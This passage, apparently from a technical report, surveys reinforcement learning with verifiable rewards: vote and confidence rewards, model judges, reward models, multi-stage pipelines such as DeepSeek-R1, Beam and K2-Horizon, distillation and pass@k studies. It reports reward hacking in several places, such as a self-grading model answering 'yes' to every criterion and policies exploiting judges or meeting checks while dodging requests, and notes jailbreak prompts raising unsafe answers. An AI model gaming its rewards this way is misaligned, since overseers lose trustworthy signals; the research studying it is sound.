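Each update makes the wrong answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote. *JURY-RL* (2026) notes that GRPO penalizes disagreement more harshly as the majority grows. If a share v of the rollouts agrees with the majority, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − v)/v) and each dissenter gets −√(v/(1 − v)). When 63 of 64 rollouts answer 2,304, the one that answers 2,048 gets −7.9. Once all 64 agree on the wrong answer, every advantage is zero and training on that problem stops.

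If 2,048 had started with the most votes, the same process would have made the policy reliably right. Easier problems should therefore gain more, because the correct answer is more likely to start with the most votes. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

Errors on one problem may also matter less when the policy trains on many. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares the updates from votes with those from a real verifier and examines whether the errors share a component. If wrong votes on different problems push the parameters in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out, while the useful updates add up.

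They don't always cancel. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that training on the model's own signals often helps at first and then collapses, and that the collapse is worse with larger training sets. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that voting can drive a policy to give the same answer to every question, which earns a perfect reward because all the rollouts agree. Its remedy is to train only on the reasoning tokens, not on the final answer.

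Other remedies add a verifier. *JURY-RL* uses votes to propose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check popular answers before training on them. Both are more reliable than voting alone, but they work only where a program can check the answer. As of November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still says that the lack of a formal account of when votes are reliable makes these methods harder to design.

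### The policy's own confidence

Voting needs short answers that a program can count, so it can't be used directly on essays. Confidence can, because a model computes probabilities for any text. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, tested a related signal. For each response, the training program computes the gradient g that would make the response more probable. A small gradient suggests that the response already fits the policy well. The score is

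S = −√T × ‖g‖,

where T is the number of tokens and ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient. The program ranks eight responses by this score and gives them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1. The factor √T is there because averaging over more tokens makes the gradient smaller. Without it, the policy learned to write very long responses and its accuracy collapsed.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards:

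| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.3% | 17.0% | 36.9% |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% |
| The policy's confidence | 57.1% | 26.8% | 24.5% |
| Gradient size | 59.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% |

The gradient reward uses no correct answers, but it worked as well in mathematics as a reward that does, and better in programming. However, both rewards that came from the model itself lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, while the reward based on correct answers raised it slightly. In a larger model, all three rewards lowered that score by about four points, so training with correct answers can also do this damage. Rewards that come from the model itself have the same weakness as voting, because a policy can be confident of a mistake.

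### Whether judges can make every field checkable

Kwok and colleagues present verification as something developers can scale up, like training. On Terminal-Bench, their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the successful attempt to the failed one in 73% to 78% of pairs, depending on the settings, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading each pair 16 times instead of once raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. If the judge's mistakes had been independent between readings, a majority vote of 15 readings would have been right about 98% of the time. The judge must therefore be making mostly the same mistakes each time, which more readings can't remove.

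There is some evidence that judges can recognize what experts prefer. Gunjal and colleagues took a practitioner-approved answer to each of about 3,000 medical prompts and edited it to make a worse version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges benefited most. But detecting planted faults doesn't show that a judge would agree with physicians about the answers a policy writes after thousands of updates, when training may have reinforced faults that the judge overlooks.

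That difference matters most when the policy can influence the judge. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model that graded itself raised its reward by answering "yes" to almost every criterion. A separate judge with fixed parameters can't change in this way, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors in applying a rubric from errors in the rubric itself. A better judge reduces only the first kind. If a medical rubric omits drug allergies, for example, even a perfect judge could give full marks to an answer that ignores them.

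Some qualities, such as variety, can't be judged from a single response. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a judge would prefer to human ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the stories win more often but also made them more alike in features such as tone and pacing. The judge saw one story at a time, so it couldn't detect the similarity, even if each story deserved its score. Their discriminator helped because it compared the policy's stories with the whole range of human ones. With it, the stories were more varied and won 22% of comparisons, up from 2%.

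When experts disagree, as they might about a poem, a model judge can at best learn the taste of the people who wrote its criteria. A question that nobody has answered yet has no reference answer to base a rubric on. A model judge can check whether a proposal for a new battery material is clear and consistent with known chemistry, but it can't determine whether the battery would work.

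## Combining verifiable rewards with human feedback and other training stages

Model judges score answers against written rubrics. RLHF, the older method, instead trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Developers of general-purpose models usually combine RLHF with RLVR, because a model that solves hard problems may still write badly or answer requests it should refuse.

### How a reward model learns preferences

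A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that people preferred. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

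P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people made.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 to a curt, correct solution to the fog problem and 1.2 to a fluent one that ends in the wrong answer, 2,304. These scores imply a 27% probability that raters prefer the correct solution. If the raters checked the arithmetic and chose it, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score and lowers the fluent solution's. If they chose the fluent solution, the loss is only 0.31, and training increases the wrong solution's lead.

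Adding 10 to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, whereas a verifier's score of 1 means that the answer passed. When raters disagree, the reward model learns the proportion who prefer each answer. If 70% prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The preferences often come from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model trained on the judgments of DeepSeek's own chat model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor length. A separate safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with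 the responses individually labeled safe or unsafe.

### Reward models and verifiers compared

| | Reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What developers supply | Compared answers, renewed as the policy changes | An answer key or tests for every task |
| Cost per rollout | A pass through a large neural network | Very little for matching answers, more for large test suites |
| Coverage | Any text | Tasks with a checkable outcome |
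| Typical errors | Raters' disagreements and shared biases | Rejected paraphrases and untested mistakes |
| Result of over-optimizing | Padding, heavy formatting, needless questions | Answers that pass the check but miss the purpose |

A reward model can score tone, helpfulness, refusals and open-ended writing, which an answer key can't, but its training data goes out of date. While training its Beam model, Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair of answers. Early on, raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything they had asked for. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and staying on topic mattered more. A reward model trained only on the early ratings would have kept rewarding longer answers.

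Reflection AI's reward model is a language model that compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. In the first version of this training, the policy's conversational score peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. Stronger judges and repeated repairs fixed this. An automatic judge calibrated on human ratings predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This close agreement is encouraging, but it is an average over many prompts and doesn't show that the judge was right about individual answers.

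A policy can also over-optimize a verifier. When Reflection AI trained Beam to obey constraints on length or vocabulary, with rewards based only on a program's check, the policy met the constraints while avoiding the request. The company then rewarded an answer only if it passed the program's check and a judge agreed that it addressed the request.

### Tülu 3: preferences first, verification last

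The simplest way to combine the two signals is to use them one after the other. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 by fine-tuning a base model on example answers, training it on preferences, and then applying RLVR to mathematics and to instructions with checkable constraints.

The preference step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO puts the policy itself into the pairwise loss by defining an answer's score as

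r = β · ln( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.14, which corresponds to a preference of 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the two apart. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The policy doesn't generate new answers for a reward model to misjudge, which makes this kind of preference training safer to run early.

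RLVR then started from a model that already wrote acceptable answers. The penalty for drifting from that model helped preserve its style while RLVR improved correctness. RLVR was also a small step. OLMo 2 was trained in the same order, with about 13 preference pairs for every RLVR prompt.

### DeepSeek-R1: reasoning first, preferences last

DeepSeek reversed the order and relied on RLVR much more heavily. It built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

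1. It collected rollouts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the earlier model trained by RLVR alone, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, first-person style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more to match. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result, which it calls cold-start data.
2. It ran RLVR on reasoning problems, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language.
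3. It sampled several answers per prompt from the new model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and other work, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps, using rules to reward reasoning and the two reward models to reward general answers.

Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models followed a similar recipe. DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage:

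| | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating, programming | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

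After imitating the cold-start examples, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower in mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. RLVR in stage 2 recovered most of the loss and barely changed how well the model followed instructions. Stage 4 brought the largest gain in preference scores. The finished model still scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero in science and 9 points lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

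DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 steps of stage 4. It found that more steps with this reward could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve. The rule-based rewards were harder to exploit, so DeepSeek could use them for thousands of steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, adds that preference rewards became practical only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is an interpretation, because DeepSeek didn't publish a run with the order reversed.

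The gain in preferred answers may be partly an artifact of the benchmarks. AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, ArenaHard, have a language model pick the better of two answers. DeepSeek used ArenaHard's judging prompt to create the pairs for its reward model. R1's score on ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in stage 4, but human raters might have seen a smaller improvement.

Even with the safety reward, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions on DeepSeek's own test, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. When the testers added instructions designed to get around refusals, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek therefore recommends that developers run a separate filter alongside the model.

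### Beam: two experts distilled into one model

Developers have recently tried to avoid training on every reward at once. Reflection AI trained two copies of Beam from the same midtrained model, an agentic expert and an alignment expert. The agentic expert learned mathematics, programming, search and other long tasks, mostly from verifiers. The alignment expert learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpful conversation from programs, rubrics and the reward model.

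Training the experts separately let Reflection AI develop and test each one on its own schedule. The agentic expert needed a very long run, while the alignment expert needed shorter runs with frequent human checks because its goals often conflict. For example, a safe answer may not follow the user's instructions. To handle such conflicts, the company ranked safety first, then instruction following, then general helpfulness.

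The company then combined the experts by distillation. It first fine-tuned a new copy, the student, on the examples used for both experts and on rollouts the experts had written. This alone didn't match their performance, so it continued as follows:

1. The student writes eight rollouts for each of 512 tasks.
2. The program assigns one expert to each rollout as its teacher. The agentic expert teaches mathematics, programming and search, the alignment expert teaches conversation and safety, and each has an equal chance of teaching instruction following.
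3. At every token, the program compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens.
4. It updates the student to reduce the difference, measured as KL(student ‖ teacher).

If the student assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two tokens and the teacher assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. This stage uses no verifier or reward model, so there are no rewards to weigh against each other.

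| | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, software | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench, following instructions | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual questions | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model kept nearly all of both experts' abilities, with a small loss on DeepSWE. Reflection AI also checked whether the model had learned to act like one expert or the other depending on the prompt. Its reasoning wasn't noticeably worse when hard problems came up in casual conversations. But it sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a new output format, so the two experts' habits hadn't blended completely.

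### K2-Horizon: five experts merged by their parameters

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a way to combine expert models that uses fewer resources. The team trained five experts from one midtrained model with 375 billion parameters, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while acknowledging gaps in its knowledge.

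The team chose to train separate experts for the five areas because, in joint training, uneven rewards can improve some areas at the expense of others, and a failure in one can spread. Separate runs also let different groups work on different clusters with their own settings. The team acknowledges that joint training would let a skill learned in one area help immediately in the others.

Merging combines the parameters directly and takes a few minutes. For most parameters, the team averages the changes over only the experts that changed them. If one expert raised a parameter by 0.010 and the other four left it alone, an ordinary average would raise it by 0.002, but this method keeps the full 0.010. In the parts of the network that process every token, all five experts' changes overlap, so the team uses another method that avoids counting shared changes twice. That second method relies on the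 changes being small, which they were, since the directions that define each parameter matrix had typically turned by less than 4 degrees.

After merging, the team fine-tuned the model on rollouts written mostly by two other open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

| | Before RL | Expert for this area | Merged model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, web research | 59.2% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 72.8% |
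| τ³-Banking, customer service | 11.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 34.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, academic questions | 15.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 37.8% | – | 46.1% | 70.2% |

The merged model did better than the search expert at search, and it improved at command-line work, which no expert had been trained on. It lost about a third of the tool-use expert's gain on customer service. On three of the four benchmarks, though, the final fine-tuning raised scores more than reinforcement learning and merging combined.

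On the command-line tasks, fine-tuning supplied behavior that the model had seldom tried and that reinforcement learning therefore had little chance to reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, repeatedly trying to interrupt a program that was still running. Reinforcement learning only reduced this to 11.6%. The fine-tuning data often showed an agent waiting instead, and after fine-tuning, the rate was below 1%. The model also learned the exact reply format that the test requires.

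No published experiment compares merging and distillation on the same pair of experts. Merging needs no new rollouts, but distillation lets developers choose a teacher for each kind of task. K2-Horizon's five experts learned from rewards given by programs and by judges with criteria or reference answers. Its results therefore don't show whether merging would preserve the conversational habits that Beam's alignment expert learned from human preferences.

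### Where the rewards conflict

Adding two rewards works badly when they have different scales. Suppose a model writes two solutions to a problem, one correct but curt and the other wrong but fluent. A verifier gives them 1 and 0, while a reward model gives them 2 and 5. The totals are 3 and 5, so GRPO reinforces the wrong answer. DeepSeek avoided this by using rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones, so the two weren't added together for the same question. It also rewarded the share of words in the right language on both kinds of prompt, but this reward couldn't exceed 1. A correct solution with 60% of its words in the right language still earned 1.6, compared with 1.0 for a wrong one entirely in that language.

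Scale problems can also arise with a single judge. When Reflection AI had a judge score conversational answers one at a time, the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. A length penalty of fixed size would matter about four times as much as intended. The scores spread out when the judge instead compared each answer with a fixed alternative.

A reward for correct answers can also discourage honesty. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Reflection AI gave the alignment expert 0.5 for declining to answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward only if the policy is right more than half the time. *K2-Horizon* uses 0.25 on questions that have an answer, which lowers the threshold to 25%. Beam's agentic expert had no such training, which probably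 explains much of its score of 0.2 on AA-Omniscience, an index that penalizes wrong answers.

Behavior learned on one task can carry over to others where it isn't useful. Reflection AI trained the alignment expert on customer-service tasks in which a simulated user withheld information, so asking questions was often necessary. The policy then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Adding penalties to the helpfulness reward reduced the problem.

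A model doesn't always get worse at a skill when developers stop training it on that skill for a while. For a quarter of the agentic expert's run, Reflection AI trained it only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. When the company then trained it only on software engineering, its scores in the other three subjects didn't fall either.

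Long reasoning causes another conflict, because it often improves correctness but makes users wait. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, so it did not discourage long reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still overthinks simple questions. In *K2-Horizon*, the tool-use expert's rollouts grew from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens while its average reward rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. Reflection AI instead told the policy how much effort to use, subtracted a penalty for length and gave no credit for correctness to rollouts that exceeded the limit. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more software tasks than before with rollouts of similar length.

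### Distillation as the cheaper route for small models

Once one model has learned to reason, developers can fine-tune smaller models on its solutions. The about 800,000 examples from stage 3 of *DeepSeek-R1* average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, which is 0.03% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model. Fine-tuning processes all the tokens of a solution at once, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate its rollouts one token at a time. The smaller model can also learn from solutions to problems it could never have solved itself.

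Experiments by Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of distillation and RLVR. They included a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Before any RLVR of its own, this version did slightly better than the original model did after RLVR on 1,209 problems. Distillation had an advantage in this comparison, because the distilled model had learned from hundreds of thousands of solutions. RLVR then improved the distilled model too, so a small model can benefit from both.

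Two of the K2-Horizon models had no reinforcement learning. After midtraining and fine-tuning on other models' rollouts, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, within eight points of the 375-billion-parameter model but well behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 79.8%.

Li and colleagues note in their primer on reasoning data that distillation can pass on more than correct reasoning, including how the teacher model formats its answers, how it expresses uncertainty and when it stops. A laboratory with the strongest model in a field has no better teacher to distill from, but it can distill its own specialized expert models, as Reflection AI did.

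### Solved rollouts as new training text

Developers can also use solved rollouts to train the next model, since a verifier has checked their results. DeepSeek used about 600,000 such solutions for fine-tuning. Others now include similar text in midtraining, where a model learns from much more of it. *K2-Horizon* describes midtraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with agent rollouts included once the team began extending the length of text the model can handle. *No Second Run* similarly used attempts at software tasks as pretraining text.

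Reflection AI's midtraining used 950 billion tokens. Much of this was text that open models had created from papers, textbooks and code, and programs or judges checked the results where possible. The company doesn't describe any of it as coming from reinforcement learning, but it fine-tuned the agentic expert on successful rollouts from an earlier Beam before starting the main run.

Rollouts could supply a lot of training text. Reflection AI's main reinforcement learning jobs produced more than 80 million of them. Assuming an average of 10,000 tokens each, that would be about 800 billion tokens, or 2.4% of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. But these rollouts came from only about a million tasks, or around 80 attempts per task, and many were failures or near-copies of each other. New tasks would add more variety than further attempts at old ones. Still, training on this text can help the next policy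 achieve its first successes on hard tasks, which reinforcement learning can then reinforce.

Li and colleagues warn that text can become less varied as each generation of models learns from the last, and that models can pass on hidden traits and private information. Keeping only successful rollouts also removes the mistakes and recoveries that an agent could learn from. In its final fine-tuning, the K2-Horizon team compromised by training on all the rollouts, including failures, for 280 billion tokens, and then on only the correct ones for another 50 billion.

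## Whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Solved rollouts can supply new training text, but their value depends on whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. If it does, computing power can take the model past the limits set by its pretraining text. Those limits remain if RLVR only makes the model write its best existing solutions more often. Researchers have tested whether RLVR adds abilities mainly by comparing trained models with their base models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

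### What each position predicts

One position, often called sharpening, is that the base model can already produce a correct solution to every problem the trained model solves, and RLVR only makes those solutions more likely. The other is that RLVR lets a model solve problems for which the base model cannot produce a correct solution.

Pass@1 should rise under either view, so the two have to be compared at large k. If RLVR only brings out existing abilities, the base model should catch up as k grows, and the trained model should solve no problem that the base model can't. If RLVR adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead at large k and solve some problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts.

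Sharpening can also leave the trained model behind. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the easier one but slightly worse at the harder one:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easier problem | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, harder problem | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@4 | 42% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

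The trained model is far better for a user who asks once, but the base model solves more problems if it gets 256 attempts.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each of several models that other groups had trained with RLVR, and from their base models. These included versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

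They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

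Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 3 points. On the new problems, pass@256 fell by 5 points, a net loss of about 43 problems. Nearly all of that loss came after step 150, when most of the gain in pass@1 had already occurred.

The base models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

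Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of the six problems it had answered correctly, and from the trained model for four of six. This is a small sample, but the curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

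The update rule made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six rules, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Entropy collapse explains only part of the loss, because raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap.

By contrast, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning it on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. Training can therefore extend the range of problems a small model can solve, at least when a stronger model supplies the text. K2-Horizon's command-line training fits this pattern. Reinforcement learning barely reduced a bad habit, but fine-tuning on other models' rollouts almost eliminated it.

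### Gains from random rewards

Some of the most striking evidence for sharpening comes from training with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answer. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from abilities the model already had. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and even for Qwen most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

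Clipping is one explanation for why random rewards have any effect, even though on average they push each token up as often as down. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20%, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction but not in the other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block downward pushes but never upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping works against large moves in either direction. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already strongly prefers.

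The answers Qwen tends to give on MATH-500 may be memorized. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

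They then trained the models on arithmetic with five or ten operations on random numbers, which can't have been in anyone's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This is some evidence that training added new ability, although comparing against more than 16 attempts would be a stricter test, and Llama's average score didn't reach the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

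Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems don't appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. The model could still have memorized the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens. In OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama models, the effect of training with random rewards depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Its explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which some random updates then reinforce.

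Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the mechanism, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that RLVR taught it new mathematics.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, is the best-known attempt at such training. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's researchers argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

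More training steps can't be enough on their own, because they made pass@256 worse in the table above. Long runs need extra measures to stay stable. In *Scaling Up RL*, a related Nvidia study, simply continuing one run caused a sudden drop in its programming score. In other runs, progress stopped and the policy moved abruptly away from the reference model. Training could continue after the researchers made the current policy the new reference model and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates.

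NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps of ProRL, improvement slowed or stopped, and performance sometimes began to fall. ProRL is still a counterexample to the claim that RLVR never extends what a model can solve, but it doesn't show that a model can keep improving indefinitely.

### Overtraining on solved problems

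Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the falling curves that doesn't require sharpening to be the only effect of training. They argue that most updates go to problems the model can already solve, where they can't raise pass@256 but still make the policy less varied.

If a problem gets one correct answer in eight rollouts and its true success rate is also 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15. Pass@256 is already 100% for practical purposes, so no update on this problem can improve it. The one success could be luck, but even a true success rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%, which leaves little room for improvement.

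A training update that raises a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, this multiplier is 256 when p is near zero, 20 at p = 1% and 0.0005 at p = 5%. Averaged over the success rates that could plausibly have produced each result, it is 8.73 for a problem with no successes in eight rollouts and 0.27 for a problem with one. The same small increase in p therefore raises pass@256 about 33 times as much, on average, for a problem with no successes as for a problem with one.

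Ordinary training can make a model more consistent on its training problems while reducing the share of harder problems it solves in many attempts. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the set). The share of problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

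Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout. GRPO couldn't have learned from these problems, because it gives every rollout an advantage of zero when the whole group is wrong. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. This makes the wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. After this training, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

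They turned this into a practical method that weights each problem by how much it can still contribute, and compared its pass@256 with an ordinary policy gradient:

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary policy gradient | Weighted by room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

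The method prevents the losses, but the evidence that it adds new abilities is weaker. It only matches the base model on three benchmarks, and its 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three of the 30 problems. Its pass@1 is also a point or two lower than GRPO's. Stopping ordinary training after five epochs recovers part of the lost pass@256 without a new method.

Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, mostly early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The average can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. The study covers models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

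In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) explains how a model can lose a solution that no update directly discouraged. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92.3% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, so GRPO usually gets no signal from that problem. Updates on other problems still change the same parameters, and the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou proposes a remedy that protects existing solutions but isn't meant to find new ones. It applies GRPO only to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts, and on the rest it penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

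### New strategies and forgotten ones

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise or lower coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems, for 200 steps of 8,192 rollouts each, and tested them on many kinds of tasks with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

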